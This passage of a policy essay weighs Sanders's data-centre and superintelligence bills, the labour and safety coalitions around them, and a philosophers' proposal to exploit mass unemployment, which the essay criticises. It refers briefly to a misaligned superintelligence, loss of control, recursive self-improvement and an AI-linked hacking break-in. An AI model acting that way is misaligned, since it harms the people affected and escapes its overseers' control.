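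Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Philip Pettit's followers would count this in the bill's favour, since they also define domination by capacity. The bill would ban Sparrow's kind superintelligence even if it never hurt anyone. By the sponsors' summary, it would also ban an obedient system that could overthrow the US government for its owner. Sanders presents the ban as protection against loss of control, but for systems this powerful it would also protect people from the systems' owners.

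### Harms that each bill would reach

| Harm | Data-centre bill | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay for data labellers in Nairobi | No | No |
| A biased welfare model like the Dutch one | Only if reviewers treated it as a product | No, because it would fall far below the threshold |
| Job losses | Yes, as a condition for new construction | Only by slowing AI down |
| Higher electricity bills | Yes | No |
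| The July break-in | No | Yes, through the ban on systems that can hack |
| A misaligned superintelligence | Only by delaying it | Yes, if officials recognised it in time |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, by protecting jobs | Very little, since no single system need be superhuman |

Neither bill would have helped the Kenyan labellers. The data-centre bill would share AI's wealth with "the people of the United States" and set labour standards for American construction sites. Some of the workers with the least power over the oligarchs Sanders attacks live in other countries and can't vote for him.

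His plan for sharing the wealth could also conflict with the pause. In June he introduced a third bill, which would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). That would largely meet the March bill's requirement that AI's gains reach everyone. But a government that paid for public services from AI profits would lose money whenever it stopped a dangerous training run, like the invented treasury that came to depend on five AI firms.

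### The cost of going without

Opponents say such restrictions would give up much of what AI could do for people. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for limits on AI since the pause letter, of slowing innovation and helping China.

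The sponsors accept that AI has benefits. Casar is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the ban, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The data-centre bill is less selective than the superintelligence bill because it would stop a site that helps to design cancer drugs as well as one that trains hackers. The superintelligence bill would allow narrow medical systems that lacked the forbidden traits, but it would permanently give up any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

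For a rough calculation, suppose that a two-year pause delays a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, so 200,000 more people die. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000. If a ban kept the treatment from patients for a century, ten million people would die, and the ban would need to lower the chance by more than one in 800.

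Those reductions are small compared with the 10 per cent risk that Evan Hubinger fears. But nobody can measure such a change, and a pause might not reduce the risk at all if another country carried on. The objection about China therefore deserves an answer, and both bills respond to it with export controls. The data-centre bill's controls would also block chips for AI use in nearly every other country, because hardly any have laws like those it describes.

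The data-centre bill's findings quote a less drastic proposal. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. People might still get the benefits later under that rule. The September bill sets no conditions for ending its ban, although a future Congress could repeal it.

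Even some people who share the fear want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### In Congress at the end of 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. In June, Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action on the March bill since the day Sanders introduced it and the Senate sent it to a committee. One forecaster with a strong record put its chance of passing at "less than zero". The superintelligence bill was also unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

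In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The September bill uses the term once without defining it, so Casar would have to decide where ordinary help from AI ends and self-improvement begins. That line is already hard to find. Earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

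### Bannon, the teachers and the actors

The bills may matter more as a focus for an alliance. On 4 March 2026, three weeks before the data-centre bill, a mixed coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its signatories, listed in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), included the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader. Bengio and AI Now Institute co-founder Meredith Whittaker also signed, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations.

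The declaration has 34 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal freedom, and the accountability of companies. It calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

The Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark, who helped to coordinate it, described the companies' course as a "race to replace" people in every job. In 2023 he had argued that extinction would make other issues irrelevant. The campaign now combines fears for jobs with fears for humanity, which suggests that he or his institute has learned the value of allies. But people can sign a list of principles without agreeing on which to sacrifice when two of them conflict, and Bannon and the teachers' union would probably choose very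 differently.

### Neighbours with a veto

Local opponents of data centres have been far more successful than any national campaign. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The township then paused data-centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew. The largest AI safety protest in US history, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew 200 people.

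Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* tells this story and cites a count by the news site Heatmap. In 2025, local opposition preceded the cancellation of more than 25 projects, worth over $50 billion, and developers cancelled about 40 per cent of the projects that met such opposition. Legislators in 12 states have proposed temporary bans. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a poll in which 65 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their community.

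In Pettit's terms, Howell's residents could stop a powerful organisation, while Amsterdam's welfare recipients could only advise one. The data-centre bill would give every affected community a veto, but a local veto only controls where a data centre goes. A developer who gave up on Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away, much as Meta moved its moderators' work out of Kenya.

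The residents' reasons also differ from those of the rest of the alliance. Almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, but data centres use little of it compared with farms or factories. The complaint about electricity is stronger, since customers sometimes pay for the new power lines and plants. Neither complaint has much to do with superintelligence, and residents who have kept a data centre out of their town may see no reason to campaign about what companies do elsewhere.

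### What unions have won

Unions have mostly fought over AI through contract negotiations. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood's actors won control over digital copies of themselves and payment when studios use them. The writers won a rule that studios cannot replace them with AI or make them rewrite AI-generated scripts, a job that usually pays less than original work. Writers can still use AI if the company agrees.

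These contracts give workers the kind of enforceable check that Pettit wants, but they protect only people with a strong union and an employer that needs them. They also leave open what unions want from national policy. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, probably could not give a clear answer. He said many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance rather than something new. That is close to the domination view and explains why a superintelligence ban might seem irrelevant to them.

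### Rival speeches and rival candidates

The two camps have often annoyed each other when they tried to work together. On 28 February 2026, the safety group Pause AI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug held a joint march in London. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and complained afterwards that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the event felt like a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He was willing to ally with people he disagreed with, but did not think the other group was cooperating with him.

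The irritation is mutual. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, while safety campaigners fear AI because it is improving so fast. The two groups can agree to regulate the companies without settling that disagreement, but they will find it harder to agree on a bill with "superintelligence" in its title.

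The two camps have also supported opposing candidates. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. Foushee narrowly won, with support from a political fund led by Brad Carson, a prominent advocate of AI safety. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of a California AI safety bill, was competing against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, Saikat Chakrabarti, for a seat in Congress. These contests involve many issues besides AI, so they don't prove that the alliance has failed, but they do show that neither camp puts AI policy above everything else when deciding whom to support.

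### A plan to use unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, suggest a much harsher way to bring workers and safety campaigners together. Their paper, published in a philosophy journal based in Cologne, argues roughly as follows:

1. Humanity's survival may require a long-lasting ban on frontier AI research.
2. Governments will pass and enforce such a ban only under strong public pressure.
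3. AI accidents might create that pressure, but companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one may come too late.
4. Sudden mass unemployment is harder to dismiss and would anger far more people.
5. Campaigners should therefore allow rapid automation and then turn the anger into support for a ban.

The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, many workers find new ones, and the rest may blame themselves for not learning the right skills, which fits what Trippenbach and colleagues heard in their focus groups. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

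They acknowledge that unemployed experts might use AI for terrorism, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and international tensions might make war more likely. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could come too late, after AI had already become dangerous, but they expect automation to come first because investors will pay for powerful models only if earlier ones make money. However, the July break-in shows that a company can build risky systems well before they replace many workers.

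Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "ethically dubious" but think it is better than allowing accidents. They argue that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

Immanuel Kant held that we should never treat people merely as means. Using people as means is often harmless, as when a passenger relies on a bus driver who has agreed to drive. The plan does serve one of workers' most important interests, because they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But it still seems to treat them merely as means, for two reasons.

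The comparison with ordinary automation is misleading. A firm that installs a machine loses nothing if its former workers quickly find better jobs, but the campaign would fail if workers did, because it needs them to suffer. The campaign also holds less promise of long-run benefits, since it aims to stop the research that might produce many of them.

The plan also depends on deceiving the workers. Some campaigners would speed up automation while others befriended the unions, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy would undermine itself if it became public. A union that calls a strike also uses hardship to win something, but its members know the purpose and can vote against the strike. Workers would have no such choice if their supposed allies secretly fought against their unemployment benefits. In Pettit's terms, the campaigners would be interfering in the workers' lives without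 any check.

The data-centre bill does almost the opposite. It makes job protection a condition of further construction, and workers can read it and decide whether the bargain is good enough. Sterri and Skjelbred would worry that protected workers lose interest in a ban. The actors' union is a small but encouraging counterexample. It won protections against AI in 2023 and endorsed Wiener's safety bill the following year.
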